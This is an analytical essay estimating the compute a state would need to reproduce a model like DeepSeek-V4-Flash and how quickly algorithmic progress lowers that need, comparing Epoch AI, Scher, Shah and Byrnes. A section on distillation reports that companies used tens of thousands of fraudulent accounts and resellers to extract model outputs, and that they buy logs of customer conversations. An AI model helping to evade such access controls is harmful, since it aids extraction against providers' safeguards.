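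A state that wants a model "as good as GPT-5.2" needs between 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training compute, if reasoning is enough, and about 10^25 FLOP, if the model must also know a lot. DeepSeek claims that Flash, when allowed to reason at length, performs about as well as GPT-5.2 on reasoning tests, but says it is weaker on factual knowledge and on the hardest agentic tasks. On one test of short factual questions, the Flash base model scored 30% and the Pro base model 55%.

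These are a developer's claims about its own models. Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek is back among the leading open weights models* (2026) gives them some independent support by ranking Pro second among open-weight models at its release, behind Kimi K2.6.

The V4 count is weakest on post-training, which the formula leaves out. DeepSeek trained more than ten specialist models, for areas such as mathematics, programming and agentic work, each by fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. It then trained a single model to imitate all of them. If ten specialists each took as many chip-hours as R1's post-training, together they would have used 1.47 million, more than half of V3's total. That is a guess, and specialists based on Flash may have needed much less because so few of its parameters are active. But the 5% used for R1 is no longer a safe allowance for post-training.

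### Other models of similar capability

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2 × 10^25 | Outside estimate from second-hand reports |
| Llama 3 70B | April 2024 | about 6 × 10^24 | Twice V3's compute, according to Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 | Formula, pre-training only |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | about 6 × 10^24 | Epoch AI's estimate |
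| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | April 2026 | 2.5 × 10^24 | Formula, pre-training only |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 9.7 × 10^24 | Formula, pre-training only |

V3 was trained with about a sixth of GPT-4's compute, and it is the better model. In DeepSeek's tests, it beat GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, by 59% to 50% on graduate-level science questions but lost by 25% to 38% on short factual questions. V3 also beats Meta's Llama 3 70B with less compute. Epoch AI attributes that gap to better algorithms, since Llama 3 lacks several of V3's design improvements.

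The sixfold saving over GPT-4 is very uncertain, however. Epoch AI grades its confidence in each compute estimate in its database. The best grade means the true figure is probably within a factor of 3 of the estimate in either direction. GPT-4 has the worst grade, a factor of 31, because Epoch AI had only second-hand reports of the hardware and the training time. GPT-4 could therefore have taken anywhere from a fifth of V3's compute to almost 200 times as much. Llama 3 70B is a better comparison because Meta publishes its weights and the estimate of its compute is far less uncertain.

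When a developer discloses nothing about a model, Epoch AI sometimes estimates its compute from its test scores. It fits a curve to the scores of models with known compute, then finds the compute that would produce the undisclosed model's score. This is reasonable for a rough idea of how large a closed model is, but it assumes that the model is about as efficient as the ones used to fit the curve. Using these estimates to measure gains in efficiency would therefore be circular, and Epoch AI itself advises leaving them out of any study of how scores relate to compute.

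### How six million dollars became the price of a frontier model

DeepSeek's report on V3 gives $5.576 million as the cost of training. Epoch AI found no sign that the company was hiding something, as some readers suspected because V3 did better than models that took more compute. If anything, Epoch AI thought the run was surprisingly expensive for a model of V3's design, given that the chips reached only 23% of their peak speed.

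Other readers accepted the number but compared it with the wrong things. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) equates it to a fiftieth of the cost of comparable models. TechSpot later compared the $294,000 for R1, which leaves out even the base model, with Sam Altman's 2023 remark that OpenAI's foundation models had cost "much more" than $100 million. Altman gave no breakdown, so it is unclear what his figure covers. Investors had already sold technology shares in January 2025 in reaction to DeepSeek's low costs, according to CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*.

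The $5.576 million covers one successful run on rented chips. DeepSeek states in the same paragraph that it excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". (An ablation experiment removes one component of a model to see how much it was helping.) The R1 figure similarly leaves out the team's first tests of its methods, which it ran on a smaller model using older A100 chips. V3's post-training also used a model from the R1 series, and V3's figure excludes the compute for that model.

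The estimate also makes no allowance for failure. DeepSeek never had to return to an earlier saved copy while training V3. V4's training became unstable several times, and going back to a saved copy did not stop the problem from returning. DeepSeek had to work out two fixes, one of which slows training by about 20% while it is switched on. A state that has never trained a large model should expect at least as much trouble as DeepSeek had with V4.

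Salaries are missing too, but the more important omission here is the price of the chips. DeepSeek's accounts assume that it rented 2,048 H800s for two months at $2 per chip-hour. Buying them at, say, $30,000 each would cost $61 million, eleven times the published figure. A state under embargo may find nobody willing to rent to it at any price, and then the dollar cost is of little use. The state needs to know how much hardware V3 took, which was 2,048 chips for eight weeks. That is a modest number of chips, about an eighth of what Meta used for its largest Llama 3 model, according to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025).

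Outside estimates of V3's cost range from tens of millions of dollars to several hundred million, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*.

### What share of the compute goes to the final run

Companies rarely reveal how they divide their compute, but two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to publish their spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, used these disclosures to compare the cost of the final runs with the companies' total R&D compute spending. They calculated the cost of each released model from its estimated FLOP, chip speed, a plausible utilisation and a rental price between $1.50 and $3. They compared this with spending from a quarter earlier, because companies pay for a model's development some months before release.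 For OpenAI, they used an earlier Epoch AI estimate for 2024.

| Company | Research and development compute | Share spent on final runs | Total for each dollar of final run (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $10.40 |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $8.10 |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $4.40 |

The companies spent the rest of the money on trial runs at various sizes, synthetic data, basic research and models they never released. If DeepSeek divided its spending as these three companies did, the compute behind V3 would have cost between $25 million and $58 million.

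These figures are rough. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model whose compute is very uncertain, and it drops to about 12% without that model. Z.ai disclosed only what it paid to outside providers, so its true share is probably lower than 12.3%. Denain and Wu also warn that they measured spending rather than FLOP. Final runs would make up a larger share of the FLOP, because they use chips more efficiently than research does, where jobs fail and chips stand idle between experiments. But spending is the better measure for estimating rebuild time, because the state has to obtain a chip even if it sits idle between experiments.

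A state that copies others may not need all these experiments. Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to use a larger part of their compute on final runs, since they can learn from the leaders which ideas work. MiniMax fits this expectation but Z.ai does not, and three companies are too few to settle the question. Both companies were also developing new products, which a state with a published recipe could skip, but their staff already knew how to train large models. For a state that follows a published recipe, multiplying the compute of the final run by 2 to 4 seems reasonable, and the upper end is close to MiniMax's multiple. This range is a judgement, so an analyst should show the result for both ends. For a state that has to work out the methods itself, the analyst should use OpenAI's factor of 10.

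### A checklist for an honest count

The European Commission's guidelines are a useful starting point for a checklist, because they specify what a developer must count when working out whether a model crosses a compute threshold. Developers may use either the formula or the hardware method, and their estimates must be accurate to within 30%. But the Commission wants to know how much compute went into a particular model, whereas the analyst wants to know how much a state would need to produce one. The Commission therefore lets developers leave out exploratory research, the testing of finished models, and the training of any model whose outputs or behaviour they distilled into the new one. That last exemption would exclude the training of V4's ten or more specialists, which a state repeating DeepSeek's work would have to do itself unless it could distil from somebody else's model.

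1. **Pre-training.** Multiply 6 by the active parameters and the training tokens, and check the answer against chip-hours if the developer gives them. V4-Flash comes to 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. At the speed DeepSeek achieved with V3, that is about 84,000 chip-days on H800s.
2. **Post-training.** Count this in chip-hours where possible. Reinforcement learning is largely inference, which keeps chips busy while using little of their peak speed, so a FLOP count makes it look smaller than it is. Include every specialist model that the state would have to train for itself. Ten at the scale of R1 would take about 61,000 chip-days.
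3. **Synthetic data.** Count everything the model generated, including what the developer threw away. In the Commission's example, a developer who generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10 must count all 100. Synthetic data that anyone can download costs the state nothing.
4. **Experiments and failed runs.** Multiply the total for pre-training and post-training by 2 to 4 for a state with a good recipe. Denain and Wu treat synthetic data as part of research, so an analyst who uses their ratios should not add it again under the third heading.

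Pre-training and post-training V4-Flash together take about 145,000 chip-days, and the allowance for experiments raises the total to between 290,000 and 580,000. A cluster the size of DeepSeek's, with 2,048 H800s, would need five to nine months, while the formula alone gives six weeks.

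## Choosing a rate at which the requirement falls

Repeating DeepSeek-V4-Flash takes 290,000 to 580,000 chip-days today, and that requirement will fall while a state collects its chips. If the annual efficiency factor (f) is 3, the upper figure falls to about 193,000 chip-days after a year. If f is 10, it falls to 58,000. Most published central estimates of f for training lie between 3 and 60. Estimates of f vary more than those of any other input in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, which models how AI could speed up AI research.

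### Matching a capability that already exists

Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to match a capability that some model has already reached. After one developer reaches a score, others usually reach it with less compute. Anyone with the models' scores, release dates and compute estimates can calculate how fast the requirement fell.

Frontier progress is the improvement that better methods would bring to the most capable models if their compute stayed the same. Measuring it directly would require training a very large model with old methods and testing it. Nobody spends that much money on an obsolete model, so researchers have to infer it.

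Catch-up is probably the faster of the two. Followers know the goal is reachable and often know roughly how the leader reached it. They can also train on the outputs of the model they are trying to match, which a leader can't do because no stronger model exists.

A state that wants a fixed capability is a follower, so the analyst needs the catch-up rate. Much of the literature is about frontier progress, because researchers want to know whether AI research could accelerate itself. Rates from that literature may be too low for estimating rebuild time.

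### Fitting a line through the cheapest models

The simplest way to measure catch-up progress needs only a list of models with their test scores, release dates and training compute.

1. Pick a score, say 30 on the Intelligence Index, which Artificial Analysis calculates by averaging several tests.
2. List every model that reached at least that score.
3. Go through the list in order of release and keep each model that took less training compute than all the models before it.
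4. Plot the compute of the remaining models against their release dates, with compute on a logarithmic scale, and draw the best-fitting straight line.
5. Read off the slope. If the line falls by 1.22 powers of ten a year, f is 10^1.22, or about 17.

Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, did this in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). He used Epoch AI's compute estimates for models from 2023 to 2025 and repeated the steps for scores from 5 to 60, in intervals of 5. The twelve factors, from the lowest score to the highest, were 16, 70, 11, 9, 210, 17, 26, 16, 30,000, 2, 11 and 6.

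Scher took their median, which is 16. He also averaged the slopes, giving more weight to the scores he trusted more, and got 57, the figure the title is based on. The average depends heavily on the factor of 30,000, and without that score it would be about 25.

The factor of 30,000 shows how the method can go wrong. The line for a score of 45 starts with xAI's Grok 3, which took a very large amount of compute. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same score with far less, according to Epoch AI's estimates. Anthropic was more efficient than xAI, but the line treats this tenfold difference between companies as progress over time. The three largest factors (70, 210 and 30,000) all come from lines that cover about a year or less, where a single gap like this can dominate the slope. The three lines longer than two years gave 16, 11 and 9.

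### Fitting a statistical model

AI models have grown larger while methods have improved, so a later model's higher score could be due to either. Researchers fit a statistical model to try to separate the two effects.

The best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). The paper uses over 200 results from 2012 to 2023, which measure how well models predicted the next word in two standard collections of text. It fits scaling laws to these results. Scaling laws are equations that relate prediction quality to the size of the model and its training data, and the paper adds an allowance for better methods over time. The compute needed for a given quality of prediction halved about every eight months, which makes f about 2.8.

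The first version of Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues' paper gave a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months for the halving time, or an f of 1.8 to 5.3. After an update to the data, the interval in the peer-reviewed version widened to 2 to 22 months, or an f of 1.5 to 64. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the rate at 2 to 6, based on the 2024 study. That figure describes pre-training up to 2023, before reasoning models existed, and its range is narrower than the updated data supports.

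Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied a statistical model to more recent language models and to tests of what they can do. No single test covers all the models, because the older ones fail the hard tests and the newer ones get full marks on the easy ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues therefore combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into one capability scale, on which GPT-4 has 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. They then assumed this relationship:

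C = k × log F + b

C is a model's capability and F is its training compute. The number k is how much capability a model gains when its compute grows by a fixed proportion, and b is the quality of its methods and data. Estimating f takes three steps.

1. Find k from models that share a recipe and differ mainly in compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues used three generations of Meta's Llama models, which gave an average of 0.168.
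2. With k fixed, work out b for every model. Among models at the frontier of capability, b rose by 0.297 a year.
3. Convert that rise into compute. To gain 0.297 units from compute alone, a developer would have to multiply it by exp(0.297 / 0.168), which is about 6. So f is about 6.

The result is sensitive to k. A low k means that compute does little for capability, so the model attributes more of the gain to methods. Llama 2 gives an f of 4 and Llama 3.1 gives 20, and Ho, Denain and colleagues could not explain the difference. Taking all three generations into account, they put f between 1 and 50.

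They also tried following the most efficient models rather than the most capable ones, which is closer to catch-up, and f rose to 9. Estimating k from every model with known compute lowered f to between 2.7 and 3.5, but this probably makes k too high, since later models also have better methods. A simple regression on compute and date gave 20. In an appendix, they fitted lines through the lowest-compute models, much as Scher did later, and got a median of 10, with individual results from 2 to 400. They considered these results less reliable than their main ones. Scher disagreed, pointing out that the main estimate uses only twelve Llama models.

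The main estimate also leaves out distilled models, because Ho, Denain and colleagues wanted to measure how compute affects models trained without a stronger teacher. Scher argues that an estimate of catch-up should include them, since followers will use existing models to train new ones whenever they can. He is right about states with access to a strong model, which most states have while open-weight models remain available. Including the distilled models made little difference, giving an f of about 5.

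### The estimates compared

| Estimate | What it measures | f | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | Text prediction, pre-training, 2012–2023 | 2.8 | 1.5 to 64 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025, main result | Most capable models, many tests | 6 | 1 to 50 |
| The same, most efficient models | Best methods at each date | 9 | 3 to 40 |
| The same, regression | All models, compute and date together | 20 | 7 to 40 |
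| The same, line fitting | Cheapest models at a given capability | 10 (median) | 2 to 400 |
| Scher, 2025, line fitting | Cheapest models at a given index score | 16 (median), 57 (weighted) | 2 to 30,000 |
| Scher, 2025, overall judgement | Catch-up in recent years and the year ahead | 20 | 2 to 200 |
| Ho, 2026, overall judgement | All training compute | 10 | 2 to 50 |

The ranges have different meanings. Some are confidence intervals, and others are the spread of results within one method. The two overall judgements are 80% intervals, so Scher and Ho each gave a one in five chance that the truth lies outside their own interval.

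The last row is from *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), a newsletter by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, who was first author on both statistical studies. He reviews the evidence, including his own, and calls it "pretty shoddy". Among the problems he lists is that one of his models assumed every developer has equally good methods at any given date, which is false. Parker Whitfill, who has made his own estimates, argued that the true rate could therefore be as much as nine times slower than Ho's estimate from the model. Ho still concludes that the requirement falls severalfold each year, because different approaches agree on that much.

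Post-training is the largest gap in the data, since developers rarely disclose how much compute they spend on it. Ho cites an informal estimate from Anthropic, given without reasoning, that better post-training alone accounts for a factor of 3 a year. Multiplying that by the 2.8 for pre-training gives about 8, close to Ho's guess of 10. No later entry in *AI software progress*, Epoch AI's collection of its work on the subject, updates the rate, so Ho's February 2026 estimate is still Epoch AI's latest.

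### Two Qwen models

Scher checked his result against two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen2.5-72B has 72 billion parameters, all active, and trained on 18 trillion tokens. The usual formula, with 10% added for post-training, gives

1.1 × 6 × 72 billion × 18 trillion ≈ 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP.

Qwen3-30B-A3B, which Alibaba released about seven and a half months later, is a mixture-of-experts model with about 3 billion active parameters. Scher put its training compute at 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about one-eleventh of the older model's. With reasoning switched on, it beat the older model. An elevenfold saving in seven and a half months is a factor of about 46 a year. At Scher's weighted average of 57 a year, the same saving would have taken 7.1 months, so the pair fits his fast estimate well.

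But the newer model writes far more before it answers. It used about 60 million output tokens on the Intelligence Index, compared with 8.5 million for the older one. Scher estimated that running the tests cost about $38 on the newer model and $3.40 on the older one. So training compute fell about elevenfold, but the cost of use rose by about the same factor. The newer model therefore suits a state with a few hard questions, but not one that screens messages in bulk. The reduction in training compute doesn't depend entirely on reasoning, though, because the two base models also performed about equally well.

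Scher chose the pair partly because both models were among the most efficient when they appeared, so it shows what is possible but is little evidence of what is typical. Other pairs give much lower rates. DeepSeek-V3 appeared eight months after Llama 3 70B and used about half the compute, which is a factor of 2.8 a year. From V3 to V4-Flash, compute fell by a factor of only about 1.2 a year, though this doesn't adjust for V4-Flash's better scores. Pairs alone can therefore support almost any value of f, depending on which are chosen.

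### Shah's objections to the fast estimate

Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the *Rosetta Stone* paper, challenged Scher's analysis in the comments under it. He first objected that two unusual models, Grok 3 and Meta's largest model of 2024, Llama 3.1 405B, were driving the results. Their developers had used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Matching either model with less compute is easy, but that is weak evidence of how quickly someone could match a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Shah suggested estimating the two cases separately.

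Scher had already recalculated every line with one model left out at a time. He then removed both of the models Shah suspected, and the weighted average fell from 57 to 44 while the median stayed at 16. Shah accepted that his claim about the two models had been wrong. He still thought the drop in the average was large for what was probably the effect of Grok 3 alone, so he preferred the median.

Shah also took the spread of the slopes as evidence that the method is unreliable. With only the best-documented compute estimates, the factors run from 1.15 to 19,400, and with Grok 4 in the data one of them exceeds 10^16. Scher agreed that nobody should trust a particular number from this method. But he argued that almost all of the results are above 3, his previous estimate, so he should raise that estimate even if he can't determine exactly how far. That seems right, since eleven of his twelve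 main factors are above 3, and keeping only the best-documented models gives a median of 13.

Test scores may exaggerate progress because, as Shah pointed out, developers increasingly tune their models to well-known tests, and test questions leak into training data over time. Scher acknowledged this problem but had no correction for it. Some evidence suggests the effect is small. Ho, Denain and colleagues compared scores on tests that leading developers report with scores on tests they don't, and found a difference worth only two or three months of progress, which was too small to rule out chance.

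Shah's objection to leaving out inference, the compute that reasoning models use to answer, matters most for a state. Scher replied that inference is usually cheap compared with what a dangerous actor can afford, citing a study in which AI systems attacked software flaws at about $24 per success. Shah agreed that cost hardly matters for a task like that, but said it does matter for harder tasks at the edge of what models can do. The importance of inference therefore depends on how many times the state needs to use the model. An analyst who uses a fast rate for training should also count inference for the same model with its reasoning included. Otherwise, some of the apparent saving is compute that the state will have to use later.

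By the end the two disagreed only slightly. Shah thought 3 was too low for catch-up progress. He considered the factors of 16 to 26, at scores of 30 to 40, a reasonable or perhaps slightly high measure of how fast the compute needed to reach a given test score falls.

### Where the gains come from

If training efficiency rose tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which OpenAI released almost six years earlier. Ho finds this hard to believe from the designs alone, which aren't very different. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) estimates that changes to the core learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the switch to the transformer, have made training less than about ten times more efficient. Byrnes allows a factor of up to 3 for mixture-of-experts designs, 1.5 for five smaller changes together, and 2 for everything else.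 A tenfold gain since 2018 works out at about 30% a year.

Byrnes attributes most of the remaining gains to better training data, distillation, and engineering that fits the software to particular chips. The engineering gains are limited because a chip can't exceed its peak performance. He also thinks the 2024 study's steady halving is mostly an effect of its method, because the transformer's advantage grows as models get larger and the study counted this as new progress. Readers replied that the experiments behind his estimate stop in mid-2023 and miss many of the improvements in DeepSeek's and Moonshot's models, and he raised his figure from between 3 and 5 to 10.

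Byrnes tested his account on nanochat, a small open project that trains a model to match GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. The training costs $73, while training GPT-2 in 2019 cost about $43,000. He tentatively splits this 600-fold saving into factors of 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for better algorithms, 2.5 for chip-specific engineering and 8 for better data. Only the algorithms and data clearly reduce the FLOP needed. Together they reduce it 40-fold over seven years, which gives an f of about 1.7.

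This figure is much lower than Scher's, but GPT-2 is very weak by current standards, and inference prices also fall more slowly for capabilities that have been common for years. Byrnes agrees that later models do far better with the same compute. He mostly disputes the cause, and a state that can obtain the better data saves as much compute as one that obtains a better algorithm.

Byrnes's critique gives two reasons to be cautious about extrapolating. Some gains happen only once, as the switch to transformers did, so a fast rate over two years may not last for five. The same gain can also be counted twice. For example, a developer might buy more chips, see the share of peak speed it achieves drop from 60% to 40%, and then have its engineers bring it back to 60%. Byrnes suspects that some industry figures count this as a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, perhaps including the guess by Dario Amodei,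 Anthropic's chief executive, of about 4-fold a year. An estimate of rebuild time should include that recovery in the figure for what the chips deliver. Including it in f as well would make the state look faster than it is.

### Two forecasts for September 2026

Scher and Shah each made a prediction that should have helped settle how fast the requirement falls. They started from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which scored 65.9 on the Intelligence Index when it came out on 29 September 2025. Epoch AI estimated its training compute at 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher and Shah each predicted the least compute that would be enough to train a model with a score of 65 one year later.

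| | Central forecast (FLOP) | Implied f | 80% interval (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher | 1.9 × 10^23 | 20 | 1.9 × 10^22 to 1.9 × 10^24 |
| Shah | 3 × 10^23 | 13 | 6 × 10^22 to 1 × 10^24 |

Shah took Scher's data at face value for the forecast, but said he expected real catch-up progress to be slower than this measure would show.

The date has passed, but nobody can get the answer from the index because a score of 65 has changed meaning. Artificial Analysis replaces tests when the best models get close to full marks. The top score dropped from 73 to 50 with version 4.0, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked in a three-way tie*. In September 2026, just before the deadline, Artificial Analysis (2026) changed the index again, dropping a science test that had been included since before the forecasts.

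These revisions can change a model's score substantially. In August, Willison (2026), a programmer who tracks model releases on his weblog, reported results that put DeepSeek's updated V4 Pro at 53. After the September revisions, Artificial Analysis listed the same model at 36 and Claude Fable 5.1, one of the strongest models in the world, at 53. No model near the frontier of efficiency could have reached 65 on the revised scale. By November the index was at version 5.0.1, which Artificial Analysis lists as having nine tests, nearly all of them different from those in use when Scher wrote.

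To check the forecasts, someone would have to run the old set of tests on recent small models and find out how much compute each took to train. The published compute counts are only suggestive. DeepSeek-V4-Flash would probably reach 65 on the old tests, since DeepSeek claims that it reasons about as well as GPT-5.2. Its pre-training took 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is above both intervals.

Qwen 3.8 27B astonished Willison by coming within a point of models with 753 billion and 1.7 trillion parameters. This looks like very fast catch-up, but a small model doesn't necessarily take little compute to train. If all 27 billion parameters are active and it was trained on as many tokens as DeepSeek-V3, its pre-training took 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, also too much for either forecast. A model with only a few billion active parameters may have caught up with far less compute, as Qwen3-30B-A3B did in 2025. So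 the forecasts remain open, and the known examples slightly favour a slower rate than both men expected.

### A low, a middle and a high factor

A single value of f would suggest more precision than the evidence supports, so an analyst should do the whole estimate three times, with f set to 3, 10 and 30.

**The low rate is 3.** It suits an optimistic estimate of how long a lock will hold. It is the historical rate for pre-training, and comparing Llama 3 70B with DeepSeek-V3 gives almost the same number. Lower figures, such as Byrnes's split for nanochat, describe old capabilities or leave out post-training. Even Shah, the main critic of the fast estimates, thinks 3 is too low for catch-up.

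**The middle rate is 10.** Ho's overall judgement is 10, and so is the median from line fitting in the *Rosetta Stone* paper. Following the most efficient models gives 9, and Shah's forecast implies 13. Scher's median is 16, but it probably includes some tuning to tests and some compute that has moved from training to inference.

**The high rate is 30.** This is above Scher's overall judgement of 20 and his weighted average of 25 when its most extreme line is excluded. The Qwen pair and the full weighted average are both above 30, but the Qwen pair is a selected example and the average depends on a few short lines. Barnett cites a range of 3 to 60 for policy purposes. An analyst who needs a worst case can also test 60, but should present it as a remote possibility.

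The choice of rate matters more the longer the state takes to build replacement chips. The table shows how many chips could do the work that takes 10,000 today if the training run stayed the same length.

| f | After 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5,800 | 3,300 | 1,100 |
| 10 | 3,200 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 30 | 1,800 | 330 | 11 |

The last figure is not credible, because no published evidence shows a capability that took 10,000 chips becoming trainable on eleven within two years. Scher's lines that cover more than two years gave factors between 9 and 16, and his own judgement of 20 covered only the last couple of years and the next one. A factor of 30 for the first year and 10 after that is safer, and leaves 33 chips after two years instead of 11. Even this assumes that the requirement has no floor, and for some capabilities it may have one. V4-Flash answers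 far fewer factual questions than the larger V4-Pro, which suggests that broad knowledge takes parameters and that better methods can't easily replace them.

The capability in question and the model from which the count begins can both justify moving away from the middle value. For a capability that depends on broad knowledge, an analyst should give the low factor more weight. For mathematics or programming, where reasoning helps most, the middle and high factors are more plausible. By Shah's argument about inefficient developers, the requirement may drop very quickly at first if the count begins with a model that took far more compute than necessary. If it begins with an efficient model such as V4-Flash, much of that easy reduction has already happened, and the high factor is less likely.

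All three factors apply to training. For chips that run a finished model, an analyst should use the slower inference rate, a factor of about 3 a year.

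## Checking whether the rebuilding state can obtain the gains

The factors of 3, 10 and 30 describe gains by the whole field, in which researchers in many countries build on one another's work. A state that rebuilds with a few thousand chips benefits only from the gains that reach it and those its own researchers find. If it had neither, f would be 1, and a year from now repeating DeepSeek-V4-Flash would still take up to 580,000 chip-days.

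### How better methods reach a state

The rebuilding state can get better methods from papers, open-weight models, recruited researchers, distillation or its own laboratories. Other countries may try to cut off its access to foreign models, services and experts. Leading developers may also stop publishing, for commercial reasons or because governments ask them to.

| Channel | If other countries isolate the state | If leading developers stop publishing |
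|---|---|---|
| Papers and code | Mostly open, since papers are easy to smuggle | Old papers remain, few new ones appear |
| Open-weight models | Mostly open, for the same reason | Downloaded models remain, no new ones appear |
| Recruited researchers | Closed, except for citizens who return | Open, and more valuable than before |
| Distillation from foreign services | Harder, through resellers and stolen accounts | Open while companies sell access |
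| Own research | Open, but limited by chips and staff | Open, but limited by chips and staff |

Even a strong developer takes most of its methods from others. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 17 pre-training methods behind DeepSeek-V3 and found that DeepSeek had developed only 5. DeepSeek's true share may be lower, because developers tend to cite their own work. A state is more likely to lose access to others' methods because developers stop publishing than because of an embargo.

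A state can use an open-weight model without understanding the method that made it more efficient. When a Chinese company releases a model that needs fewer chips to run, every state that downloads it can immediately use fewer chips. If the releases stop, the state keeps the models it has downloaded, but they stop improving.

Published papers describe the experiments that worked. Hiring someone who has spent two years at a leading developer also tells the state which ideas failed, so it can avoid trying them again. This benefit is hard to quantify. A recruit's knowledge goes out of date, so one round of hiring gives a single gain and no lasting increase in f.

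### Distillation and the disputes over it

Companies routinely use distillation to make small versions of their own models. It becomes contentious when a company trains on a competitor's model outputs. According to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026), people have speculated that this kind of distillation explains DeepSeek's large advance in 2025.

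Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) contains the most detailed accusation. Anthropic said that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which is useful for training a reasoning model. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

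Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, but the companies got access through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Refusing to sell to a state is therefore not enough to cut off its access.

In September the US National Security Agency accused six Chinese firms of extracting capabilities from American models (EconoTimes, *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*, 2026). At the end of that month OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026). OpenAI traced related activity to more than 15,000 users and linked a core group of them to Moonshot. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* covers that case and a later press report that DeepSeek and Moonshot had both relied heavily on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model,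 to train their newest models. The later report rests on anonymous sources, and nobody has published logs or training data that would confirm it.

Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* reports that Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique when they met their American counterparts in July, and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft. It also describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, which found that the practice had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industry. Reuters is a more neutral source than Anthropic or OpenAI, which compete with the companies they accuse.

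None of this evidence shows how much compute distillation saves. EconoTimes notes that the disclosures do not measure distillation's role in China's AI sector, and The Straits Times reports that distillation can't reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced chips. Anthropic claims that extraction at scale itself requires advanced chips, and presents this as an argument for export controls.

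A rough calculation suggests that extraction takes little compute. If each of the 16 million exchanges ran to 10,000 tokens, which is probably generous, they would total 160 billion tokens, or 0.5% of the 32 trillion on which DeepSeek pre-trained V4-Flash, and Anthropic's own chips generated the answers. The student still needs a base model, and if the developer uses the stolen material to set tasks for reinforcement learning, the student has to attempt them on the developer's own chips. Distillation could therefore save a lot of compute for a state that can download a base model, but a state that must pre-train one would still need most of the compute.

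Companies are trying to stop distillation. Anthropic says its newer safeguards have cut the amount of data distillers collect by 90% to 99%, and that it often bans accounts within two hours of a campaign starting. But Tom's Hardware reports that foreign developers also buy logs of conversations that ordinary customers had through legitimate accounts, which is much harder to stop.

A state can also use a downloaded open-weight model as the teacher, without anyone's permission. Tom's Hardware repeats a South China Morning Post claim that Thinking Machines, an American start-up, used models including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its own model. An embargo can't stop a state from using a model it has already downloaded, but the teacher won't improve unless the state gets a newer release.

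### Gains that grow with the size of the run

Some methods save the same proportion of compute in training runs of any size, but others save a larger proportion in larger runs. A trend measured on the largest runs may therefore overstate what a state with few chips can expect.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training small versions of the transformer and the design it replaced, the LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads text one token at a time. They compared the compute each needed to reach the same loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. The transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than the LSTM at about 10^15 FLOP, and 26 times less at about 3 × 10^16 FLOP.

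The results for each design fit a simple equation:

loss = 1.9 + A × C^(−α)

C is the training compute, 1.9 is an estimate of the error that no model can remove, and A is a constant for each design. The exponent α determines how quickly the loss falls as compute increases, and is 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. To match a transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM therefore needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or about C^1.39. The transformer's compute advantage grows as C^0.39, a factor of about 2.4 for every tenfold increase in C.

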